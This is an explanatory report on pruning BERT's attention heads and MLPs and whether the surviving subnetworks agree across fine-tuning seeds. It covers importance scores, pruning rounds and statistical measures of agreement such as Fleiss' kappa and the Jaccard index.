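# Do the same parts of BERT survive pruning in every fine-tuning run? Stability across random seeds and what it means for interpretability

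## What is being compared when BERT is fine-tuned and pruned several times?

BERT is a neural network for processing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It comes trained on a large body of general text, and users train it further, or fine-tune it, on a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A fine-tuned copy has more parts than the task needs, so researchers can switch many of them off, or prune them, and keep most of the accuracy. The remaining parts form a subnetwork. One possible interpretation is that the model does the task in this subnetwork.

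Fine-tuning involves chance, so two copies of BERT trained on the same task from the same starting point end up with different weights if their random seeds differ. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine tasks, pruned every copy, and found that the surviving parts differed from run to run. How much this matters depends on what the runs have in common and what varies between them.

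### The parts of BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base, the size that Prasanna and colleagues pruned, has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Every layer revises these vectors in two steps.

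The attention block comes first and moves information between tokens. It contains 12 attention heads working in parallel. For a given token with vector *q*, a head computes a weight for every token in the sequence and takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors:

$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x},q)=W_o^h\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,W_v^h x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

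Each head has its own four matrices *W* and a width *d_h* of 768/12 = 64. The block's output is the sum of the outputs of its 12 heads. The model has 12 layers, so it has 144 heads.

The second step is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately, expanding it to 3,072 numbers and compressing it back to 768. Each of the 12 layers has one MLP. These dimensions imply that a head has roughly 197,000 weights and an MLP roughly 4.7 million, so removing one MLP removes as many weights as removing 24 heads.

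A residual connection adds each block's input to its output, so a model can still work after parts of it are deleted. Setting an MLP's output to zero passes the vectors on to the next layer unchanged, and zeroing one head removes one of the 12 terms in the sum of head outputs. Structured pruning removes whole heads and whole MLPs, and the result can be written as a mask of 156 ones and zeros, one for each part.

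### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the nine tasks

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on a collection of books (800 million words) and on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to predict them, and also to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels. This stage, called pre-training, took four days on specialised hardware and produced the weights that everyone who uses the model downloads.

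Fine-tuning adds one new layer to BERT. BERT places a special classification token at the start of every input, and that token's final vector serves as a summary of the input. The new layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per possible answer, which gives a score for each answer. For a yes-or-no task on BERT-base, the matrix has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. These weights start out random, while the rest of the model starts from its pre-trained values. Training then adjusts all 110 million parameters on labelled examples, usually in about three passes over the data. This takes an hour or less on a single specialised processor, so it is easy to repeat.

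"The same head" has a clear meaning across runs because they share a starting point. The seventh head of layer 3, for example, begins every run with identical weights, so its survival can be compared between runs. If two networks start from unrelated random weights, nothing links the seventh head of one to the seventh head of the other.

The tasks come from *GLUE*, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing English datasets. Several of the tasks concern entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another.

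| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are these sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson correlation |
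| QQP | Are these two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | accuracy |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does the first sentence entail the second? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Is this the right reading of an ambiguous pronoun? | 634 | accuracy |

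Matthews correlation suits CoLA, whose two classes differ in size, because uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Fine-tuning is most erratic on the tasks with the smallest datasets. In WNLI, some development examples share a sentence with a training example but have the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data will get them wrong. Prasanna and colleagues consider their WNLI results unreliable.

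### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it fixes every random choice the program then makes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues name two such choices in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020): the starting weights of the task layer and the order of the training examples. A third is dropout, which zeroes a random tenth of the values inside the network at each training step to discourage overfitting.

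Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. They used separate seeds for the task layer's starting weights and the data order, and ran every combination. On RTE the scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Varying only the data order gave 6.6 points, and varying only the task layer's starting weights gave 6.7. Either source alone produces nearly the whole spread, even though the task layer makes up only 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On the much larger SST-2 dataset, the spread was under 0.3 points.

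Part of the RTE figure comes from failed runs that ended near the level of guessing. Zhang and colleagues traced many such failures to the training recipe. The optimiser commonly used for BERT left out a correction that matters in the first few hundred steps, and without it 48% of their RTE runs finished below 55% accuracy. When they restored the correction and fixed other poor defaults, the failed runs disappeared. Better training settings can therefore largely fix wildly unstable scores. Whether runs with similar scores are also similar internally remains an open question.

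Fine-tuning runs with different seeds can give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, with five seeds per task and measured how often two runs made the same prediction for the same example. Agreement was 98.1% on SST-2 and 96.8% on QNLI. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question-answering task from outside GLUE, accuracy varied between seeds by about a quarter of a percentage point, yet two runs disagreed on roughly one example in twenty.

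A new seed is a fairly mild disturbance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, in five test cases that included BERT on SST-2 and RTE. Initialisation and data order contributed about equally to the variance in scores, and initialisation generally contributed less than half as much as resampling the training data. Comparisons of pruned BERTs vary the seed but keep the training data fixed.

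They also start every run from the same pre-trained BERT, so the results don't include variation from the pre-training seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined each of seven pre-training seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and attributed 89.9% of the variance in outcomes to the pre-training seed. In this report, "seed" alone means the fine-tuning seed.

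In the central study, Prasanna and colleagues describe their five runs as five random initialisations of the task-specific layer, but do not say whether data order and dropout changed too. Dodge and colleagues note that earlier work generally used a single seed for initial weights and data order, so all three probably changed together. If so, the experiment can show that the surviving parts depend on the seed, but it cannot separate the effects of initialisation, data order and dropout.

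### How pruning became a tool of interpretation

Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster. The idea that pruning might also explain a network grew out of work published in 2018 and 2019. None of that work examined whether a second training run would give the same result.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied a translation model whose encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 6 layers of 8 heads. They first assigned roles to heads. A head counted as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. It counted as syntactic if its largest weight identified a grammatical partner, such as the subject of a verb, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between the two words. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest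 words in the sentence.

They then attached a gate to each head, a multiplier that could fall to zero, and continued training with a penalty proportional to the expected number of open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU, a standard translation score, by 0.15 from about 30. On film subtitles, keeping only 4 of the 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25. The heads with positional and syntactic roles were pruned last. This result made survivors look meaningful because the pruning procedure used no information about grammar, yet it kept the heads with a grammatical description.

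In the same experiment, every role was still present with 17 heads left. With further pruning, however, some roles moved from pruned heads to remaining ones, and positional heads began to track syntax as well. Voita and colleagues also found the same kinds of role in models trained for German and French, which is evidence that roles recur across separately trained models. They did not report repeating the pruning with another seed.

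Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without any further training. Later accounts tend to conflate their results for removing heads from one part of a model with those for removing heads throughout it. When they removed one head at a time from a large translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, they could cut any single layer down to its best head without a significant loss. When they removed heads across the whole model, they could remove about 40% of BERT's heads and about 20% of the translation model's before performance fell sharply. These results show that most heads are dispensable while the others remain, but not that most can be removed together.

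Michel and colleagues introduced a score for choosing which heads to remove together, based on how sensitive the model's error is to each head. Prasanna and colleagues later used the same score. Michel and colleagues also tested whether important heads stay important on new material. The effects of removing each head on two different test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and they concluded that the most important heads were in a sense universal. They used the same trained model on both test sets, so the result doesn't show whether the same heads would be important after another fine-tuning run.

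Both papers are still standard references. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites them on head redundancy, alongside newer evidence that a head's effect depends on which other heads are present. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces the redundancy in a simplified mathematical model, which needs roughly one head per hidden feature of the data, and the rest can be removed.

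Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from the same starting values, reaches at least the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained the network, deleted the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again, usually over several rounds. In small image-recognition networks, the tickets had 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. When they kept the same mask (the choice of which weights to keep) but drew new random starting weights, the advantage disappeared. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists scalability and the lack of an agreed experimental setting among the open problems.

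The lottery ticket hypothesis needs some adjustment to apply to BERT. A ticket in the original sense is a set of individual weights tied to one random initialization, whereas nearly all of BERT starts fine-tuning from pre-trained values and only the small task layer is random. The hypothesis is also only that a good subnetwork exists, so it allows for a network with many winning tickets.

Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the BERT study, combined these ideas in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an essay for a wider readership in The Gradient. If BERT has so many spare parts, researchers could prune it to the essential ones and study what those do, using "pruning as a technique for model analysis rather than model compression". The plan assumes that particular heads and MLPs hold what a task needs, and that pruning keeps those and removes the rest. Every run on a task starts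 with the same pre-trained parts and uses the same training examples, so if the assumption is right, we might expect the same parts to survive each time.

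## How does pruning decide which heads and MLPs survive?

Whether the same parts survive in every run depends partly on how the pruning procedure picks them. BERT-base has 156 heads and MLPs to keep or remove, which gives 2^156 (about 10^47) possible masks, too many to try. Even testing the removal of each part separately takes up to 156 evaluations per step. Prasanna and colleagues instead estimate the importance of every part at once, remove the parts with the lowest estimates, and repeat until the model has lost about a tenth of its score.

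### The importance score

The method attaches a mask variable to each part. For head *h* in layer *l* this is a number ξ that multiplies the head's output, and for the MLP in layer *l* it is a number ν that multiplies the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{h=1}^{12}\xi^{(h,l)}\,\mathrm{Att}^{(h,l)}(\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}_{\mathrm{out}}(z)=\nu^{(l)}\,\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(z)+z$$

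With every variable at 1 the model is unchanged, and setting one to 0 removes that part. The formulas also make sense for values in between, so we can ask how the loss *L*, the error that training reduces, responds when someone turns a head down slightly. Taylor's theorem extends that slope to complete removal:

$$L(\xi=0)-L(\xi=1)=-\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi}\right|_{\xi=1}+\frac{1}{2}\left.\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \xi^2}\right|_{\xi=c}\qquad\text{for some } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

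The first-order estimate drops the last term, which describes how the slope changes along the way. The importance score is the average size of what remains, taken over examples *x*:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Prasanna and colleagues took this score from Michel and colleagues and extended it to MLPs by replacing ξ with ν. The second form follows from the chain rule. A head scores high on an example if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to changes in the direction of that output. One forward and one backward pass, as in a training step, gives the derivatives for all 156 heads and MLPs.

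Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) introduced the estimate in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where they used it to prune image-recognition networks. They ignored the second-order term largely because calculating it takes a lot of computation.

The absolute value stops positive and negative effects from cancelling. Suppose the derivative for a head is +0.4 on half of the examples and −0.4 on the other half. The head matters on every example, but the signed average is zero, while the average absolute value is 0.4. Training makes such cancellation normal, because multiplying a head's output by ξ is the same as multiplying its output matrix by ξ, and training has already adjusted that matrix to lower the average loss. If training had fully converged, the signed average over the training data would be zero for every head. Molchanov and colleagues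 point out that the derivative still varies between examples. If it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In that case, the score measures how much a head's effect varies between examples.

Because the score takes the absolute value of the derivative, it does not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, and a harmful head can outrank one that helps a little. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) uses the same derivative but keeps its sign. A negative value means that amplifying the head would lower the loss, and a positive value means that amplifying it would raise the loss.

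Ignoring whether a part's removal raises or lowers the loss seems to matter less than one might expect. Molchanov and colleagues took a network fine-tuned to recognise bird species and measured how the loss changed when they removed each of its 4,224 feature maps, roughly the counterpart of heads, one at a time. Pruning in order of the absolute change preserved accuracy better than pruning in order of the signed change, even though the signed order starts with the maps whose removal lowers the loss. Michel and colleagues likewise found that pruning by importance score worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head alone.

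### Comparing heads from different layers

Raw scores can be much larger in some layers than in others for reasons unrelated to how much the model needs the heads there. Following Michel and colleagues, Prasanna and colleagues divide each head's score by the length of the vector of scores in its layer, a step known as ℓ2 normalisation:

$$\hat I^{(h,l)}=\frac{I^{(h,l)}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\left(I^{(j,l)}\right)^2}}$$

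Molchanov and colleagues compared the first-order ranking with the measured effects of removal in the bird-species network. Across all layers, the rank correlation was only 0.14 with raw scores but 0.73 with normalised ones. The estimate is therefore informative but far from exact, and most of its value for comparing layers comes from normalisation.

Normalisation also makes a head's survival depend on how its score compares with those of the other heads in its layer. If 12 heads in a layer have equal raw scores, each gets 1/√12, or 0.29, whether the layer as a whole matters a lot or very little. Normalisation can't be used for MLPs, because each layer has only one and its normalised score would always be 1.

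### The rounds of removal

Prasanna and colleagues combine the scores with a limit on how much performance the model may lose:

1. Compute the scores of the heads and MLPs on the task's development set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training.
2. Switch off the 10% of heads with the lowest scores, about 14 of the 144, and the one MLP with the lowest score.
3. Test the model on the development set. If it keeps at least 90% of the full fine-tuned model's score, start another round.
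4. Once joint removal reaches the limit, continue with heads alone, and then with MLPs alone.

The weights don't change during these rounds. The last two phases remove parts that the joint phase left in place, since a model may need all of its remaining MLPs but not all of its remaining heads.

The order matters because heads and MLPs interact. When Prasanna and colleagues removed only heads, 22% of heads survived in more than half of the nine tasks, compared with 49% when they removed MLPs as well. They interpret this to mean that a model with fewer MLPs has to rely more on its heads. Whether a head survives therefore depends partly on what else the procedure has removed.

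The 90% limit is a convention, and how strict it is depends on the task. On SST-2, average accuracy falls from 93% to 84%, still far above the 51% baseline of always giving the most common answer. On RTE, it falls from 63% to 57%, against a baseline of 53%, so the subnetwork keeps 90% of the score but only about 40% of the full model's advantage over the baseline. On WNLI, the full model scores 34%, below the 56% baseline, which puts the limit at about 31%. A model that has lost nearly everything and always gives the same answer can pass, so the procedure removes almost all of BERT.

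### A small example

In this example, a model has two layers with three heads each, and pruning removes one head per round. The scores below are invented, and the normalisation covers only the remaining heads.

| Head | Layer | Round 1, raw | Round 1, normalised | Round 2, raw | Round 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.060 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.923 |
| B | 1 | 0.030 | 0.429 | 0.030 | **0.385** |
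| C | 1 | 0.020 | **0.286** | – | – |
| D | 2 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.398 |
| E | 2 | 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.597 |
| F | 2 | 0.006 | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.697 |

C has the lowest normalised score in the first round, so pruning removes it. Without normalisation, D would have been removed first, because its raw score is much smaller than C's. If accuracy then falls from 90% to 88%, pruning continues because accuracy is still above the 81% limit.

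Removing C changes the model, so the other heads' scores change. In the second round, B has the lowest score, by 0.013, so the procedure removes it, although D would have been next on the first-round scores. A has become more important, which lowers B's normalised score even though B's raw score is unchanged, and D's score has risen. Accuracy is now 83%. Removing a third head would lower it to 78%, below the limit, so A, D, E and F survive.

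Suppose another fine-tuning run gives B a raw score of 0.032 in the second round, with everything else equal. B's normalised score becomes 0.406, just above D's 0.398, so the procedure removes D and leaves A, B, E and F. A difference of 0.002 in one raw score changed which of the two survived, and the final mask doesn't show how close the decision was. Such close decisions are common in BERT because many heads have nearly equal scores.

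In practice, pruning removes about 14 heads at once using a single set of scores. If two heads can substitute for each other, both may score low while both are present, and both may be removed in the same round. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) avoids this by recomputing the scores after each head is removed. With about 20% of its heads left, a BERT model still had 90.1% accuracy, compared with 96.8% before pruning. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from recomputing, because the paper also uses a different gradient score and compares its method with random pruning and a ranking based on attention patterns.

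### Magnitude pruning

Prasanna and colleagues also used magnitude pruning on every fine-tuned copy. As in the original lottery ticket experiments, this method removes the individual weights closest to zero, wherever they are in the model.

| | Structured pruning | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|
| What goes | whole heads and MLPs | individual weights |
| Ranking | importance score, from gradients on the development set | absolute size of the weight |
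| Each round | 10% of heads and one MLP | the smallest 10% of weights |
| Limit | 90% of the full model's score | 90% of the full model's score |

Neither method prunes the embeddings, the stored vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The remaining layers of BERT-base have roughly 85 million weights, so a magnitude mask has about 85 million entries, while a structured mask has 156.

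Magnitude pruning ranks the weights without any examples and uses the development set only to decide when to stop. A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input. In the bird-species network, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.33 between the size of a feature map's weights and the measured effect of removing it, compared with 0.73 for the first-order score. That test concerned whole feature maps, and magnitude may be a better guide to single weights. Magnitude pruning also leaves subnetworks that are hard to interpret part by part, since most heads will lose some weights and keep others.

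### Choosing and testing on the same examples

Structured pruning uses the same development set to compute importance scores, to decide when to stop pruning, and then to measure how well the subnetwork performs. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the development sets as "oracles" for finding the best possible heads and MLPs for a particular model and task.

The result shows that, with only the surviving parts, this fine-tuned model keeps about 90% of its score on the examples used to choose them. It doesn't measure how well the model generalises to new examples of the same task. SST-2 has 872 development examples, so at 84% accuracy the sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points even for a mask chosen without looking at them. A mask selected on those examples will also tend to score better on them than on new ones, which gives the chosen subnetwork an advantage over a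 random one of the same size.

*TextPruner* (2022), a software toolkit for pruning language models, computes its scores on either the development set or part of the training set. Michel and colleagues' single-head result for BERT still held when they chose each layer's best head on 5,000 MNLI training examples and tested on the usual validation set.

The problem is less serious for comparisons between seeds. All five runs on a task use the same development set, so the pruning data can't account for differences between their masks. If each run had used its own sample, the masks would probably have differed more.

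### What the score can miss

The first-order estimate is least reliable when the loss is flat near the full model and steep further away. If a model is very confident about an example, turning one head down slightly barely changes the loss, so the derivative is close to zero, but removing the head entirely might still reverse the answer. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a score that includes the second-order term. If the first-order term is zero on every example and the curvature is uniform, this score is proportional to the squared size of a head's output, whereas the first-order score is zero for every head.

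*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) uses another remedy, adding up gradients along the whole path from no attention to full attention. With only 10% of heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60% with this method and about 40% with the first-order score, which is not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The two methods otherwise performed comparably, so the first-order score's weakness may show mainly under heavy pruning.

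Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, identify a different gap. The score depends on a head's output and the gradient, but doesn't separately account for where the head attends. A head that concentrates on one word can get a similar score to one that spreads its attention over the sentence. Choi and colleagues pruned BERT by the usual score and examined the stage at which accuracy drops sharply. In an SST-2 example that the pruned model got wrong, some removed heads had attended strongly to sentiment words, while some surviving heads attended to uninformative ones.

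Their alternative adds a term for attention entropy. If a head gives token *i* the attention weight *p_i*, the entropy is −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*, which is low when attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out. They rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

$$\mathrm{HIES}_h=\alpha\,\hat I_h+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\widehat{\mathrm{AE}}_h\right)$$

The combined measure therefore gives focused heads a higher score. With half of BERT's heads removed, the average score over eight GLUE tasks was 81.4 with the combined measure and 79.5 with the importance score alone. The largest gain was on CoLA, from 59.5 to 68.5. With 10% of heads removed, there was almost no difference between the two measures.

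I put more weight on these results than on the SST-2 example, because strong attention to a word doesn't prove that a head affects the answer. However, Choi and colleagues tuned α separately for each task and pruning level, and the plain score has no α to tune.

In their paper, "stability" means how well a pruned model holds up against the unpruned one, not stability across fine-tuning runs. They repeat the pruning with five random seeds, but report the average and spread of accuracy, not the overlap between the surviving heads. Their BERT models are published copies that others had already fine-tuned, so the seeds presumably affect the pruning rather than the fine-tuning, for instance through the choice of the 32 examples used to compute the scores.

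In one of their comparisons, on CoLA, pruning by the importance score removed heads mainly from the lower layers, while pruning by the combined measure removed them from the lower, middle and upper layers. So even within a single fine-tuned model, which heads survive depends on the criterion used to rank them.

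## How is agreement between runs measured, and what counts as low?

Researchers compare fine-tuning runs by applying the same pruning criterion to each and comparing the resulting masks part by part. They can match parts across runs because every run starts from the same pre-trained model. Five runs on one task give a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each run and a column for each of the 144 heads.

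Prasanna and colleagues summarise these tables with survival frequencies, Fleiss' kappa and Cochran's Q test. More recent work on circuits, subnetworks that researchers identify as carrying out a particular behaviour, often uses the Jaccard index instead. The same five masks can look similar on one measure and dissimilar on another.

### Survival frequency

If a head survives in *n* of *M* runs, its survival frequency is *p̂* = *n*/*M*. Prasanna and colleagues give this number for every head and MLP on every task, together with a standard deviation across runs. Each entry in the table is either 0 or 1, so the variance follows from the frequency:

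$$s^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

With five runs, the standard deviation is 0 for a head that survives in none or all of them, 0.45 for one or four survivals, and 0.55 for two or three. It identifies the heads on which the runs disagree, but it adds no information to the survival frequency and doesn't distinguish a head that survives once from one that survives four times.

In the essay for The Gradient, Rogers reports that about 70% of heads have a standard deviation between 0.45 and 0.55. Those two numbers are the only possible nonzero values, so about 70% of heads survived in some runs but not in others. The remaining 30% survived in every run or in none.

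### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa summarizes the whole table in one number. Statisticians devised it for cases such as several doctors diagnosing the same patients, where some agreement would occur even if the doctors were guessing. Here the runs correspond to the doctors and the heads to the patients.

Two runs agree on a head if both keep it or both remove it. If *n_f* of the *M* runs keep head *f*, the share of pairs of runs that agree on it, averaged over all *d* heads, is

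$$\bar P=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d}\frac{n_f(n_f-1)+(M-n_f)(M-n_f-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

If the runs keep a share *p̄* of the heads on average, the agreement expected by chance is *P_e* = *p̄*² + (1 − *p̄*)². Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the runs achieve:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

An invented example shows the calculation. Five runs produce these survival counts:

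| Runs in which a head survives | Number of heads | Standard deviation | Agreeing pairs of runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 | 0 | 10 |

The agreeing pairs add up to 940 out of 1,440, so the average agreement is 0.653. The runs keep half of the heads on average, which makes chance agreement 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.153/0.5, or 0.31. Two runs agree on about two heads in three, but most of that agreement would occur by chance.

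The same problem arises in feature selection, where an algorithm chooses which of many measurements, such as the activity of thousands of genes, a predictive model should use. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of how consistent such choices are. They compared them against five requirements:

- The measure works when the subsets differ in size.
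- It rises as the variance in the selection of each feature falls.
- Its bounds do not depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum only when all the subsets are identical.
- Its expected value is constant if the selection is random.

None of the 15 met all five. Nogueira and colleagues therefore constructed a measure that does, starting from the variance of each feature's selection:

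$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f}s_f^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

They then proved that for tables of ones and zeros this is Fleiss' kappa. In the example, the average variance is 0.174 and the denominator is 0.25, which again gives 0.31. So kappa is a rescaled average of the squared standard deviations and can be calculated from the survival frequencies. Its lowest possible value is −1/(*M* − 1), or −0.25 for five runs, because five masks can't all be opposites of one another.

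### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index compares two subnetworks *A* and *B* by dividing the number of parts they share by the number found in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For more than two runs, researchers usually average the Jaccard index over all pairs. In the example, a head that survives in three of the five runs is shared by three pairs, and a head that survives in all five is shared by all ten. Two runs share 47 heads on average. If every run keeps 72 heads and every pair shares 47, then 72 + 72 − 47 = 97 distinct heads survive in at least one run of each pair, and the Jaccard index is 47/97, or about 0.48.

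Random masks also overlap, and Nogueira and colleagues found that the Jaccard index meets all of their requirements except correcting for this chance overlap. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, uses *k*/(2*d* − *k*) as the chance value for two random subsets of *k* parts out of *d*. For 72 heads out of 144 it is 0.33, so the 0.48 in the example is only 0.15 above chance.

This gap matters for BERT because the share of surviving heads varies between tasks and pruning methods. The next table holds kappa at 0.3 and changes only the share of heads each run keeps.

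| Share of heads kept | Jaccard index by chance | Jaccard index at κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Light pruning gives a high Jaccard index even if the runs agree no better than they would under heavy pruning. The index also changes if we count the removed heads instead of the kept ones, while kappa stays the same. With 70% of heads kept and a kappa of 0.3, the index is 0.65 for the kept heads and 0.34 for the removed heads.

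One remedy is to divide the Jaccard index by its chance value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this for circuits found with three seeds. Each circuit is a small fraction of all possible edges, the connections between parts of a model. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the median Jaccard index was 0.53, or 205 times its chance value. On a task of completing the documentation of a computer function, the median was 0.76, or 45 times its chance value. The second task has the higher index but the lower ratio because the ratio depends heavily on circuit size. For masks that keep 72 of 144 heads, the ratio can't exceed 3, so ratios from edge circuits and from pruned BERTs aren't comparable.

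Overlap can also be many times the chance value and still be small. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model with the same number of heads and MLPs as BERT-base, using thousands of combinations of settings. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14, about 45 times the chance value for a circuit of median size, but the median pair shared only 4% of its edges. Mahale comments that beating chance is weak evidence when chance overlap is this small.

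*Circuit Condensation* also reports containment, the share of the smaller subnetwork that lies inside the larger one. This is useful for structured pruning, which stops at a performance limit and can leave a different number of heads in each run. Suppose one run keeps 84 heads and another keeps 60 of those 84. Containment is 1, while the Jaccard index is 0.71 and kappa is 0.68. The runs would agree on which heads matter most and differ only in where pruning stopped. Containment also needs a chance baseline, because a random set of 60 heads would have, on average, 58% of its members among the other run's 84.

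### What chance alone produces

Some heads would survive in all five runs even if pruning were random, so being one of these "super-survivors" doesn't by itself show that a head is essential to the model. If each run kept half of the heads at random, a given head would survive all five with probability 1/32, which gives an average of 4.5 super-survivors out of 144 heads. If each run kept 70%, the average would be about 24.

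| Runs survived | Invented example | Random, 50% kept | Random, 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 25 | 22.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 45.0 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 25 | 45.0 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 22.5 | 51.9 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.5 | 24.2 |

A count of super-survivors means little without knowing how many heads each run kept. Twenty-two super-survivors would be strong evidence of agreement if each run kept half of the heads, but no evidence if each run kept 70%.

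With looser cut-offs, too, the number of components that pass by chance depends on how many each run keeps. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, analyses only the components that appear in at least four of five circuits found with different seeds. If each run kept a random half of BERT's heads, about 27 would pass this test, and if each kept a random 70%, about 76 would. The test is far stricter for individual neurons in one of the protein models, because each circuit kept only 2.8% of them on average. At that rate, about three neurons in a million would pass by chance. In fact, 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in any circuit passed.

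These baselines treat all heads alike, but Prasanna and colleagues found that BERT's heads with high importance scores tend to be in the earlier and middle layers. A preference for certain layers raises kappa even if the choice of heads within each layer is random. Suppose every run keeps 70% of the heads in six layers and 30% in the other six, picking them at random within each layer. Kappa would be 0.16, even though all heads in a layer are equally likely to survive. A stricter baseline would shuffle the survivors within each layer and recompute kappa. Without it, we can't tell whether a kappa of this size reflects agreement about individual heads or only about layers.

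The baseline also has to match the size of each mask. Mahale converted every circuit into a short statement about where in GPT-2 small a behaviour is located and how large the circuit is. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random circuits, so the search was more consistent than chance. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, the figures were 73% for discovered circuits and 68% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes. The pooled comparison reversed the result because very large random circuits involve every head and MLP, and so all produce the same statement.

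### What counts as a low kappa?

Nogueira and colleagues adopt a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and those above 0.75 are excellent. The example's 0.31 is poor on this scale but would be "fair" on another common one. Both sets of cut-offs are conventions, and neither comes from studying neural networks.

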